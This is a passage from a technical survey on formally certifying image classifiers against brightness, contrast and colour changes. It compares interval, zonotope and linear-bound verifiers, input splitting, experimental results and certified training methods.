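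Neighbouring pieces often produce similar values inside the network, so a verifier can sometimes reuse a proof. After proving one piece, it widens that piece's intervals at some middle layer as far as it can while the proof still holds through the remaining layers, and stores the result as a template. If a later piece's intervals at that layer fit inside the template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. Das and colleagues found that the benefit varies widely and is unlikely to appear when different pieces make different ReLUs unstable. In tests where a few pixels could change arbitrarily, their method for deciding where to use templates was on average 1.13 times as fast as the existing one. Those tests are weak evidence about brightness changes.

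Mohapatra and colleagues reduce the computation in another way, which they call implicit splitting. The program calculates the range of each unit on every piece, merges those ranges, and builds one set of lines for all the pieces. This takes about as much computation as a single run, but the shared lines can be looser than separate lines for each piece.

### Clipping

Clipping bends the path of the shifted images, so b + x no longer describes every pixel. The bend fits into a ReLU network exactly, because

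clip(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1).

When z is below 0, both terms are 0. When z is between 0 and 1, only the first term is active and the result is z. When z is above 1, the result is z − (z − 1) = 1. Mohapatra and colleagues use this identity to write a combined gain and shift with clipping as one extra ReLU layer. The layer needs two ReLUs per pixel, or 1,568 for an MNIST digit.

Most of these ReLUs are stable in an ordinary photograph. A pixel that starts between β and 1 − β never reaches either limit, so both of its ReLUs are stable. If β is below 0.5, each pixel closer to black or white has one unstable ReLU.

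The black background of MNIST digits is a problem. A black pixel under a clipped brightness shift b has the value ReLU(b), which DeepPoly bounds between 0 and 0.05 + 0.5b when β = 0.1. At b = 0.1, every background pixel should equal 0.1, but these bounds let each one take any value from 0 to 0.1 regardless of its neighbours. Averaged over the range of b, the gap between the bounds is half the width of the pixel interval [0, 0.1], so the added layer recovers only part of the lost link between pixels.

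Splitting the range of b at 0 removes this loss. A black pixel stays at 0 when b is negative and equals b when b is positive. A white pixel stays white when b is positive and darkens by |b| when b is negative, so both kinds of pixel have exact formulas on each side of the split.

Pixels that are nearly black or nearly white start to clip at other values of b. In an ordinary image file, every pixel value is a whole multiple of 1/255, so every b at which a pixel starts to clip is too. Only 51 such multiples lie between −0.1 and 0.1, from −25/255 to 25/255. Cutting the range at all of them gives at most 52 pieces, however many pixels the image has, and on each piece every pixel's value is exactly a straight-line function of b. The verifier may still need finer cuts because of the ReLUs inside the network.

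Mohapatra and colleagues proved that if one pass of a verifier based on linear bounds certifies a set of images, the same pass also certifies every weighted average of those images. As a result, a proof for rotation can be impossible without cuts. In their example, the average of two rotated pictures of a 3 looks like an 8, so a network that classifies all three images correctly cannot pass a check that covers both rotations at once.

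The average of two unclipped brightness shifts is another brightness shift, so the theorem creates no obstacle there. With clipping, it can, because the average may not be a brightness shift. For example, a shift of 0.1 turns pixels of 0.95 and 0.5 into 1 and 0.6. Averaging the original and shifted images gives 0.975 and 0.55, but the shift that takes the second pixel to 0.55 takes the first to 1. These extra images are much closer to real shifts than the worst images in a pixel box, but they can still prevent a proof.

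For changes with more complicated curves, a verifier can calculate lines for each pixel directly. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunovic, Baader and colleagues, 2019) does this for rotation and scaling. According to Cohen and colleagues, the method fits a line to sampled values, then moves it far enough to cover everything between the samples. A clipped brightness shift needs no sampling because the position of each bend is known.

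### Noise, gain and colour

The added layer can combine a brightness shift with pixel noise. Elboher and colleagues let each copied pixel x′ᵢ vary by up to ε and leave b as it was. x′ᵢ + b is still linear, even though both terms are now unknown.

A gain is harder to combine with noise. If noise n changes a pixel before the gain c multiplies it, the result is

c(x + n) = cx + cn.

The last term multiplies two unknowns. Verifiers typically accept only weighted sums with fixed weights, so Elboher and colleagues report no immediate way to encode the combination. If the noise is instead added after the gain, the pixel is cx + n, which is linear in both unknowns because x is fixed.

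This also suggests a workaround for the first case. The product cn is at most (1 + γ)ε in size, so we can replace it with independent noise with that limit. With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.2, the limit is 0.06. The proof remains valid, but it covers some images that cannot occur. When c is 0.8, for example, the real noise is at most 0.04.

The same problem arises when a gain c and a shift b are combined. Applying the gain first gives cx + b, which is linear in c and b, but applying the shift first gives c(x + b), which contains the product cb.

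In a colour image, each pixel has separate values for red, green and blue. The tools discussed here also handle changes in hue (the position on the colour wheel), saturation (how vivid the colour is) and lightness (how close it is to white). Mohapatra and colleagues show that each of these changes, applied to a fixed image, is a function of one number that is straight except for a few bends, so ReLUs can represent it exactly.

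Saturation is the simplest. If a pixel has lightness L and saturation s, changing s by t turns the red value R into

L + (R − L)/s · clip(s + t),

and green and blue follow the same rule. Everything except t is a known constant for the given pixel. For hue, each of the three colour values rises, stays level or falls as the hue moves around the wheel, which produces bends at whole-number positions on a scale from 0 to 6.

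Lightness is the closest to a brightness shift. Let L′ be the new lightness after clipping. The new red value is

L′ + (R − L)/(1 − |2L − 1|) · (1 − |2L′ − 1|).

The last factor rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and we can write it as ReLU(2L′) − 2·ReLU(2L′ − 1) + ReLU(2L′ − 2). (The ReLU version printed in the paper has a slip and gives |2L′ − 1| instead.)

For a grey pixel, R equals L, the second term disappears, and the lightness change is the same as a clipped brightness shift. For coloured pixels, the two changes can differ. For example, a pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 has a lightness of 0.4. Raising the lightness by 0.1 produces 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, while a brightness shift of 0.1 produces 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. A certificate for one change therefore does not cover the other on colour photographs.

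### Following the line exactly

The scores of a ReLU network with one input b are piecewise linear in b, with bends where some unit's input crosses zero. If we find every bend, we can check the whole range of b exactly.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) present an algorithm for this, ExactLine, in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. It starts with the two ends of the range. A layer of weighted sums turns a straight segment into another straight segment, so the program computes only the ends. At a ReLU layer, each unit's input changes at a constant rate along the segment and crosses zero at most once. If the input is p at the first end and q at the second, with opposite signs, it crosses zero a fraction p/(p − q) of the way from the first end to the second. The program adds a point there, then treats each shorter segment separately in the next layer.

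The margin over each rival class is a straight line between neighbouring points, so its lowest value is at one of the points, and the verifier only has to check those. In the averaging network, the bends are at b = 0.02 and b = 0.05.

| Shift b | Margin of class A |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 |

Four evaluations prove that the margin never falls below 0.02. With the original constant of 0.02 instead of 0.05, the same calculation gives a margin of −0.01 at b = 0.05. This is the counterexample that was missed by testing only the darkest, original and brightest pictures. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that sampling had similarly missed a zone of "strong left" advice inside a region of "weak left" advice when they applied their method to one line of inputs to an aircraft collision-avoidance network.

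The method also handles clipping. The program follows b through the added layer, and the clipping ReLUs contribute bends like any others.

The problem is much easier with only one unknown. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete in general, but along a line the worst-case work is polynomial in the network's width if the number of layers is fixed. For l layers of d units, Sotoudeh and Thakur give an upper bound of order d^l on the number of segments.

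That limit still grows exponentially with depth. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the maximum number of pieces for a network with one input is exactly the product of (width + 1) over the layers, provided each layer has at least three units. Three layers of 100 units could produce 101³ = 1,030,301 pieces.

Typical networks seem to be far from this maximum. Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) prove in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* that a very wide network with random weights has, on average, about as many pieces as units. For the same three layers, that would be about 300 pieces along the entire number line. The theorem covers untrained networks in the limit of infinite width, so it is only a guide to how many pieces a trained classifier will have.

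Measurements on trained networks are more directly useful. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted the pieces along the straight line from a black image to test images from CIFAR-10, which amounts to applying every gain from 0 to 1. With some outlying images excluded, the averages for three networks were about 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces. A narrower range of gain covers a shorter part of the same line, so it cannot contain more pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur also found up to five times fewer pieces in networks trained to resist small changes to their inputs.

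Their program took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units. On the largest networks it took over an hour, mainly because of max-pooling layers, which keep only the highest value in each small window and add more bends. Storing the internal values at thousands of points often required hundreds of gigabytes of memory, so the program had to divide the line into parts.

The method is exact only in theory, because the program uses rounded arithmetic and may place a bend slightly wrong. Sotoudeh and Thakur consider these errors small, but a certificate with a margin very close to zero would need a separate bound on them. The method also requires a single unknown. If shift and gain vary independently, the images form a two-dimensional surface, and checking one line across it does not cover the rest.

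When there are too many segments, a verifier can give up some precision. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2020) describes ApproxLine, a method that replaces groups of short neighbouring segments with boxes. In a small example, it puts five of a path's six segments into one box, leaving four points to store, two for the box and two for the remaining segment. ApproxLine carries the boxes forward with interval arithmetic and keeps the remaining segments exact.

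Mirman and colleagues developed ApproxLine for networks that generate images, where the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of layers. They consider this growth less of a concern for classifiers. ApproxLine scaled to networks with nearly 100,000 units. It gives the same result as ExactLine if it never uses a box, and it becomes ordinary interval bound propagation if it boxes the whole segment before the first layer.

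## What verifiers have proved in experiments

We can find by hand where a method loses precision on a network with one or two hidden units, but for a trained network with thousands of units, the practical way to learn how often a method proves a prediction robust is to run it on real images. The main experiments on brightness date from 2018 to 2022. Several used only ten images per network because one check could take an hour or more.

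### Boxes against zonotopes

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. They paired each image with six values of δ, giving 60 properties per dataset, and tried to prove each property with boxes (pixel intervals) and with zonotopes. They used the brightening set, which lets nearly white pixels lighten independently. Their largest fully connected networks, in which each unit receives every output of the previous layer, had nine layers of 200 units.

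| Network | Proved with boxes | Proved with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, nine layers of 200 units | 11 of 60 | 43 of 60 |
| CIFAR-10, nine layers of 200 units | 25 of 60 | 35 of 60 |

These totals overstate both methods' performance because ten of the 60 properties are trivial. Those ten use δ = 0.001, where the set contains only the original image, and both methods prove them. Of the other 50 properties on MNIST, boxes proved one and zonotopes proved 33.

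Gehr and colleagues report that boxes proved nothing on this MNIST network above δ = 0.005, so the one remaining proof was at 0.005. At that setting, only pixels at 254/255 can change, and they can rise only by 1/255. Boxes therefore failed on nine digits out of ten even though the pictures could hardly change. The losses that multiply from layer to layer had become larger than the margin.

Gehr and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. On the MNIST network, boxes proved none of the properties at δ = 0.025 or above, while zonotopes proved 80% of them at both 0.025 and 0.045. On the CIFAR-10 network, the two methods proved the same properties at the two largest values of δ. The checks took up to 1.5 minutes on the MNIST network and up to an hour on the CIFAR-10 network.

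Gehr and colleagues also gave Reluplex, a complete verifier from 2017, one hour per property on the fully connected MNIST networks. They compared it with a more precise version of AI2 that tracks up to 64 zonotopes at once.

| Network | AI2 with 64 zonotopes | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| Six layers of 200 units | 57 of 60 proved | 3 of 60 proved |
| Nine layers of 200 units | 45 of 60 proved | none proved |

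Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for properties that AI2 had proved. Reluplex did find counterexamples to some properties on the largest network, which AI2 is not designed to do.

The notebook *Certification of Robustness using Intervals* runs a similar test on the whole MNIST test set, with an ordinary seven-layer network. When each pixel may change by up to 0.01, its comments call the share of images certified "very low" and much lower than zonotopes would give. The notebook then certifies brightening at δ = 0.005. Only pixels at 254/255 can change at this δ, so even a high certified share would be weak evidence of robustness to brightness changes.

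### A network that steers a car

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, tested a change closer to a true brightness shift. They ran their verifier, Neurify, on a network with 30,000 input values and 10,276 ReLUs that computes a steering angle from a camera image. Because the network outputs an angle rather than a class, they tried to prove that the angle stays within 30 degrees of its original value. They used ten random images and allowed one hour per check. The sizes in the table appear to be on the 0 to 255 scale of an image file, so 10 would be about 0.04 on a 0 to 1 scale, and 100 about 0.39.

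| Change | Largest size | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel independently | 1 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Each pixel independently | 10 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Brightness shift | 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Brightness shift | 70 | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Brightness shift | 100 | 10% | 70% | 20% |

The two rows at size 10 are the most informative. The network, the largest change and the time limit are the same, yet Neurify refuted the property for every image when pixels could vary independently and proved it for every image under a brightness shift. A more precise verifier could not have proved the property for the boxes, because each box contained images that pushed the steering angle too far, although none of the brightness shifts inside it did.

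Neurify proved the brightness property by splitting every pixel's interval at the same time. The first split gives two boxes, one with the upper half of every interval and one with the lower half. Further splits produce a chain of smaller boxes along the line of shifted images. Together, these boxes cover every uniform shift but leave out most of the images in which some pixels lighten while others darken.

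The refutations are weaker evidence than the proofs, because a counterexample from one of these small boxes may not be a uniform shift.

The results for gains were similar. Neurify proved all ten cases when the image could darken or brighten by up to 1%. When it could darken to half its original brightness, Neurify proved one case, refuted two and ran out of time on seven. When it could brighten by a factor of up to 2.5, Neurify proved none and refuted five.

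The 30-degree tolerance is generous, since a case counts as proved even if the car could steer 29 degrees away from its original course. These results are therefore better evidence of what the verifier could handle than of how safe the network was.

### How much the added layer helps

Mohapatra and colleagues instead searched for the widest range over which the verifier could prove that each image's prediction held, and averaged the results over 200 random test images. They did this first with pixel intervals and then with their added layer. Their clearest figures are for lightness, which is the same as a clipped brightness shift for grey pixels but not for coloured ones.

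| Network | Pixel intervals, one width for all pixels | Pixel intervals, a width for each pixel | Added layer | Added layer and splitting | Nearest failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, six layers of 2,048 units | 0.00043 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 0.00096 | 0.002 | 0.080 | 0.273 | 0.303 |
| Traffic signs, four layers of 256 units | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.134 | 0.332 | 0.365 |

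The last column comes from a grid search, which runs the network at many evenly spaced values and records the smallest change that alters the prediction. A sound verifier's average certified range cannot exceed this figure.

The added layer widened the certified range by a factor of 27 to 47 compared with pixel intervals fitted to each pixel. Splitting widened it by a further factor of 2.5 to 5, to 90–93% of the distance to the nearest failure found. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, pixel intervals certified a range smaller than one step in pixel value in an image file, about 0.004.

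This is a fair test of the added layer because the network and the images stay the same across each row. The gain is smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. According to the introduction, the added layer without splitting improves on the baselines by two to three orders of magnitude. In the table, it improves on the weakest baseline by 54 to 109 times, and the improvement passes 100 times on all three networks only after splitting.

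Mohapatra and colleagues say they evaluated "random targeted attacks", which usually means checking one randomly chosen rival class per image. If so, each certified range rules out only a switch to that class, and the range that rules out a switch to any class may be narrower.

For hue and saturation, the added layer gave a range about 8 to 25 times as wide as the fitted intervals did. Mohapatra and colleagues also certified brightness shifts together with gains of up to 1%, 3% and 5%.

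### Brightness mixed with rotation and scaling

Balunovic and colleagues tested brightness changes only in combination with geometric ones. Their tool, DeepG, bounds each pixel's value with linear functions of the rotation angle, the brightness shift and the other parameters. They compared it with a method that computes an interval for each pixel, and passed the output of both to DeepPoly. They started with 100 random images from each dataset, including Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and removed those that the network already misclassified.

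| Dataset and geometric changes | Gain | Shift | Attack succeeded | Proved with intervals | Proved with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5° | 5% | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| MNIST, shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2% | 2% | 0.001 | 0% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, rotation 10° | 2% | 0.01 | 3.6% | 0% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1° | 1% | 0.001 | 3.8% | 0% | 54.4% |

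The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks had 9,618 units and the CIFAR-10 network had 45,216. Within each row, only the description of the input changes, so DeepG's advantage over intervals comes from that description. But the brightness shifts were tiny: 0.01 is about two and a half brightness steps in an image file, and 0.001 is about a quarter of a step. The results mostly concern rotation and scaling, so we can't tell from them how large a shift DeepG could certify if only brightness changed.

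In the first row, the attack found no failures, but DeepG certified only about a third of the images, which leaves the other two thirds undecided.

### How VeeP chooses the next piece

The most detailed results on brightness alone come from VeeP, a tool by Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen. It uses the added layer and passes each piece of the range to GPUPoly, a verifier that calculates straight-line bounds on graphics processors (GPUs).

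To choose the width w of the next piece, VeeP combines the speed formula given earlier with a prediction of the verifier's lower bound on the margin. The prediction follows the curve

lower bound = P + Q·e^(Rw),

where P, Q and R are numbers that VeeP fits to earlier results. A wider piece makes more ReLUs unstable and the lines around them looser, so the bound falls faster and faster.

Fitting this curve takes at least three points. Running the verifier just to collect them would waste time, so VeeP reuses the results of its last two pieces, assuming that the curve changes little from one piece to the next. The third point is a piece of width zero, which is a single image, so VeeP gets its margin with almost no computation by running the network once. It then moves the two older points up or down by the change in this starting margin.

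Predicted widths can still be wrong, so VeeP adjusts them. If a narrower piece failed recently, it reduces the new width to the smaller of the last width that succeeded and the last that failed. It also subtracts a small constant, but never lets the width fall below 0.00001. A bad prediction slows verification but does not make it unsound.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen give more detail on the photograph mentioned earlier, for which VeeP fixed the first two widths and predicted the third. The network is AlexNetTiny, a smaller version of the 2012 image classifier AlexNet. The last column follows from their reported speeds, if they measured time in seconds.

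| Piece | Width | Margin at its start | Lower bound over the piece | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1.51 | 1.50 | 31 s |
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.51 | 1.38 | 34 s |
| 3 | 0.0028 | 1.52 | 0.01 | 32 s |

The prediction for the third piece was almost exactly right, since a slightly wider piece would probably have pushed the bound below zero. The margin at the start of each piece barely changed, so the network was not close to changing its label there. The verifier's lines were too loose to cover more than 0.0028 at a time, less than one brightness step in an image file.

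The time per piece hardly depended on its width, so VeeP covered the range faster with wider pieces. VeeP next chose a width of 0.0025. At that width, covering the target range of 0.2 would take 80 pieces and about 43 minutes.

When brightness and contrast vary together, the range becomes a rectangle, and VeeP covers it with squares. In an example with an MNIST digit, both quantities go from 0 to 0.08. VeeP first lays a row of squares along the brightness axis. The first square is 0.018 wide, so it also covers contrast changes of up to 0.018, and VeeP starts the next row there. It adds rows until the squares cover the whole rectangle.

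### What VeeP certified

To gauge how far a perfect verifier could have gone, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen ran a grid search on each image for the smallest brightness change that altered the label. The percentages below show how much of the range up to that change each method certified, on average. The last two rows are averages over ten images and the others over 50. ImageNet contains colour photographs, here at 224 by 224 pixels.

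| Dataset and network | Units | Average target | VeeP | Branch and bound | Uniform splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SuperConv | 88,000 | 0.61 | 100% in 0.5 min | 100% in 1.16 min | 98% in 4.1 min |
| MNIST, fully connected | 50,000 | 0.15 | 100% in 1.9 min | 100% in 11.5 min | 100% in 13.4 min |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 50,000 | 0.30 | 100% in 3.5 min | 100% in 15.5 min | 100% in 27.9 min |
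| CIFAR-10, ResNetTiny | 311,000 | 0.42 | 100% in 7.9 min | 100% in 32.1 min | 89% in 60.6 min |
| ImageNet, AlexNetTiny | 444,000 | 0.22 | 95% in 68.8 min | 59% in 87.6 min | 59% in 82.7 min |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 558,000 | 0.41 | 100% in 88.4 min | 58% in 150 min | not tested |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 600,000 | 0.42 | 92% in 130 min | 6% in 180 min | not tested |

A result near 100% means the verifier has proved the label stable almost up to a shift that is known to change it, which leaves little unknown in that direction. A lower percentage is harder to interpret, because the verifier may have run out of time, its bounds may have been too loose, or the grid search may have missed a smaller shift that also changes the label. In that last case, the verifier could not have reached 100%.

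On the small networks, all three methods usually finished, and VeeP mainly saved time. On AlexNet, branch and bound ran for its full three hours and certified only 6% of the range, while VeeP certified 92%. On a network this large, branch and bound spends much of its time on pieces that are far too wide to certify.

The number of units in a network is a poor guide to how long verification takes. SuperConv has more units than the fully connected MNIST network, but VeeP covered a range four times as wide on SuperConv in about a quarter of the time.

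For most of the smaller networks, each method had one GPU and up to 90 minutes per image. For the larger ResNet18 and AlexNet, it had eight GPUs and up to three hours. AlexNet took an average of 130 minutes per image, or about 17 hours of GPU time. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen replaced AlexNet's max-pooling layers with convolutional ones because GPUPoly did not support max-pooling. They had trained both AlexNet versions to resist small changes to their inputs, so an ordinary AlexNet might give different results.

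Adding contrast made the problem much harder. On SuperConv, the average time rose from half a minute to 26 minutes for a similar range. On ResNetTiny, even with eight GPUs instead of one, VeeP needed 73 minutes to certify 96% of the target. Branch and bound certified 49% and uniform splitting 30%.

In a second experiment, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen removed the time limit and tested brightness and saturation on ResNetTiny and AlexNetTiny. VeeP was up to 4.4 times as fast as branch and bound and up to 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting. They also simulated an ideal method that always uses the best next width, without counting the time needed to find it. VeeP took 1.2 times as long as this ideal. Better choices of width could therefore save little more time, and any large improvement would have to come from the underlying verifier.

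All three methods used the same verifier and added layer, so these experiments isolate the effect of the splitting strategy. However, they test it on the hardest range possible, because each target ends at a known failure. Someone who only needs to certify a small shift would probably see a smaller difference between the methods. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen note that uniform splitting can cover the easier part of a range faster if it uses wide pieces.

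### Which results can be compared

The percentages in these studies count different things, so ranking the tools by them would be a mistake.

| Work | What could change | Size of the change | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehr and colleagues | nearly white pixels, each independently | δ up to 0.085 | share of image and δ pairs proved |
| Wang and colleagues | brightness of the whole image, both directions | up to about 0.39 | share of ten images proved |
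| Mohapatra and colleagues | lightness of the whole image | as far as the proof succeeds | average certified range |
| Balunovic and colleagues | geometry, gain and shift together | shift up to 0.01 | share of correctly classified images proved |
| Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen | brightness of the whole image, one direction | up to the nearest failure found | share of that distance certified |

VeeP's 95% on AlexNetTiny means that the certified range was, on average, 95% of the distance to the nearest failure found, not that 95% of photographs passed a test. None of these studies reports certified accuracy for a plain brightness shift at one fixed β.

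VeeP's ranges are also one-sided. A certified range from 0 to 0.2 covers only lightening by up to 0.2, whereas β = 0.2 covers darkening as well. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen describe brightness as a linear feature, which suggests that they did not clip pixel values. If so, their figures cannot be compared directly with results for clipped shifts.

Comparisons are most reliable within a single study that changed one thing and kept the network and images the same. Such comparisons support using one brightness number shared by all pixels instead of a separate interval for each pixel, and adapting the width of the pieces of the brightness range as the proof proceeds. They don't show whether Neurify in 2018 was better than DeepG in 2019.

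### What current tools can handle

Verifiers have improved since these experiments. At the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues ran 13 tools on 3,373 problems from 24 regular benchmarks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, and gave one wrong answer. Vibecheck came second with 3,108 solved problems.

Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools, as in the previous year, calculate linear bounds on GPUs and use branch and bound when those bounds are inconclusive. SuperSimple, an intentionally simple entry, looks for a counterexample, then calculates linear bounds without splitting. It solved 1,551 problems, or 46%, which gives a rough idea of how much the leading tools gain from their refinements.

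One entry, Agate, used the method closest to the simplest one described here, interval bound propagation with splitting of the input range. It produced 254 proofs but finished last with a score of zero. This is weak evidence against the method, because a late bug made Agate's counterexamples invalid and led to 955 incorrect results.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 input values. Its 18 problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. Most of the other image networks were far smaller. The classifiers for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, two datasets of small colour photographs, had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The two vision transformers, which use the design behind many current AI models, had fewer than 80,000 parameters each because their proposers had shrunk them to make verification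 possible.

Proposers choose problems that separate good tools from weak ones, so the 94% does not estimate how many ordinary images these tools can certify. For CIFAR-100, they removed images that a basic linear-bound method could certify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack had found a counterexample.

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe tests a uniform brightness shift, although they had not yet received descriptions of a few others. The closest test may be in Relusplitter, a benchmark that takes problems from older benchmarks and rewrites their networks to make the proofs harder. One of those older benchmarks is Cifar Biasfield. In imaging, a bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across a picture, so some areas lighten more than others.

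Another benchmark, MetaRoom, covers tiny camera movements, each described by a single number. Its proposers converted each movement into a lower and an upper bound for every pixel, so the verifier has no information about how the pixels change together.

The competition includes several problems that, like a brightness shift, have only a few inputs. In one benchmark, five numbers control a network that generates pictures of a road, and a second network uses the pictures to estimate the distance to the car ahead. Another benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs each. Proofs about these networks once took anywhere from seconds to days, and the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per problem.

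Current tools could probably certify VeeP's networks faster than VeeP did in 2022, but the competition did not test this.

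## Training or building classifiers so that the check succeeds

The experiments so far tested ways to improve the verifier for a network that was already trained. A developer can also change the network, either by training it on the verifier's bounds or by building it so that a brightness shift cannot affect the result.

### Stable networks without proofs

A classifier can keep its label at every brightness in a range and still fail the interval check, because ordinary training does not aim for tight bounds. Albarghouthi notes that anyone can rewrite a network so that it computes the same function but the verifier fails on it. For example, suppose a hidden value lies between 0 and 0.1. We can create two identical units that each multiply it by 100, then add one unit's output to the score of class A and subtract the other's. The score stays the same, but its interval bounds widen by 10 in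 each direction.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) show in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* how large the gap can be in trained networks. They started from networks trained adversarially, which means a program searches for harmful pixel changes and trains the network on the altered images. They then used certified training, which minimises a loss computed from interval bounds. Each pixel could vary independently, so the certificates also cover uniform brightness shifts of the same size.

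| Dataset and largest change | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Withstood attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | adversarial | 99.43% | 93.83% | about 0% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | certified | 98.85% | 94.64% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | adversarial | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | adversarial | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
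| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

"About 0%" means that α,β-CROWN certified none of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds allowed for each. Ten images is a small sample, but the result was the same for all five adversarially trained networks in the study. After certified training, the verifier could certify nearly every prediction that withstood the attack. Certified training lowered ordinary accuracy only slightly on MNIST, but by almost 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

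### The training loss

Ordinary training minimises a loss, a number that is small when the correct class is far ahead. If s is the score of the correct class and sᵢ the score of another class i, the usual choice is

loss = log(1 + Σ exp(sᵢ − s)),

where the sum runs over all the other classes. The training program changes the weights in small steps that reduce the average loss over the training images. Certified training with intervals adds a few operations to each step:

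1. Replace each pixel of a training image with an interval.
2. Compute bounds for each layer, by the rules given earlier, until every class has a lower and an upper bound on its score.
3. Take the worst-case scores, which are the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bound for every other class.
4. Put these scores into the loss and change the weights to reduce it.

This fits into ordinary training software because, as Albarghouthi points out, the interval operations have usable gradients almost everywhere.

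In the two-pixel network, class A's score lies in [0, 0.4] and class B's is always 0.1. The worst-case scores are therefore 0 and 0.1, which give a loss of 0.744, compared with 0.644 for the ordinary scores. Changing the second pixel's weight from −1 to −0.5 raises the hidden unit's lower bound to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The worst-case loss falls to 0.621, and the margin is now at least 0.15, so intervals can certify the image.

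The original unit gave 0.2 at every brightness, but after the change its output rises from 0.35 to 0.45 as the picture lightens. Training on pixel intervals penalises weights of opposite signs, which are the ones that cancel a uniform shift. It can therefore make a network easier to certify but more sensitive to brightness.

The worst-case loss from intervals is an upper bound on the true worst loss over the set of images, and the loss on an attacked image is a lower bound. Minimising the upper bound alone tends to sacrifice too much accuracy, so recent methods mix the two. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

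α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (loss on attacked images).

Melis and colleagues replace the second term with one that trains the network to give attacked images the same class probabilities that an adversarially trained network gives the originals. As they lowered α, ordinary accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. A mixed loss is no longer an upper bound, but this doesn't weaken the certificates, because a sound verifier checks the finished network separately.

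According to earlier work cited by Melis and colleagues, loose intervals train better networks than tighter bounds do because tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and harder to minimise. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) cites a theoretical result that networks that intervals can certify are universal approximators, so they can in principle approximate any continuous function. It also cites a result that interval certification has fundamental limits.

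Since 2018, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved more at 2/255 than at 8/255. When Kaulen and colleagues carefully tuned the original interval method, it reached 55.99% at 2/255, about nine points below the newest result in the table above. At 8/255 it reached the 35.35% mentioned earlier, only half a point below the newest result. Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly use the test images to choose training settings. Choosing the settings on separate images almost always gave worse results, so many published figures are probably too high.

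### Training on a range of brightness

The intervals in the training loss can come from a parameter interval instead of pixel noise. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) does this for rotation, scaling and similar changes, together with a clipped gain and shift. Its verifier combines splitting with pixel intervals.

Ideally, the loss would average the worst-case loss over all the pieces, but that would take too much computation at every training step. Instead, the program picks a random parameter value θ each time and uses only a small interval around it:

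κ · (loss at θ) + (1 − κ) · (worst-case loss on [θ − ν, θ + ν]).

The weight κ falls from 1 to 0.5 during training, while ν grows from zero to its final size. Over many steps, the random intervals cover the whole range.

Three of their tests include gain and shift. The comparison networks were adversarially trained on randomly transformed images and certified with DeepG, the verifier by Balunovic and colleagues described earlier.

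| Changes | Ordinary accuracy, comparison | Certified, comparison | Ordinary accuracy, interval training | Certified, interval training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: scaling 5%, rotation 5°, gain 5%, shift 0.01 | 99.3% | 34.0% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| MNIST: shearing 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, gain 2%, shift 0.001 | 99.2% | 72.0% | 99.1% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10: scaling 1%, rotation 1°, gain 1%, shift 0.001 | 73.2% | 43.0% | 71.3% | 42.3% |

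DeepG's figures come from 100 images, while the others come from all 10,000 test images. On the same 100 CIFAR-10 images, interval training reached 49%. (DeepG's 43.0% appears to be the same result as the 54.4% given earlier, which was calculated only over correctly classified images.) In the first test, certification took 0.0048 seconds per image, compared with 155 seconds with DeepG. The two approaches use different networks and different verifiers, so the table does not show the effect of training alone.

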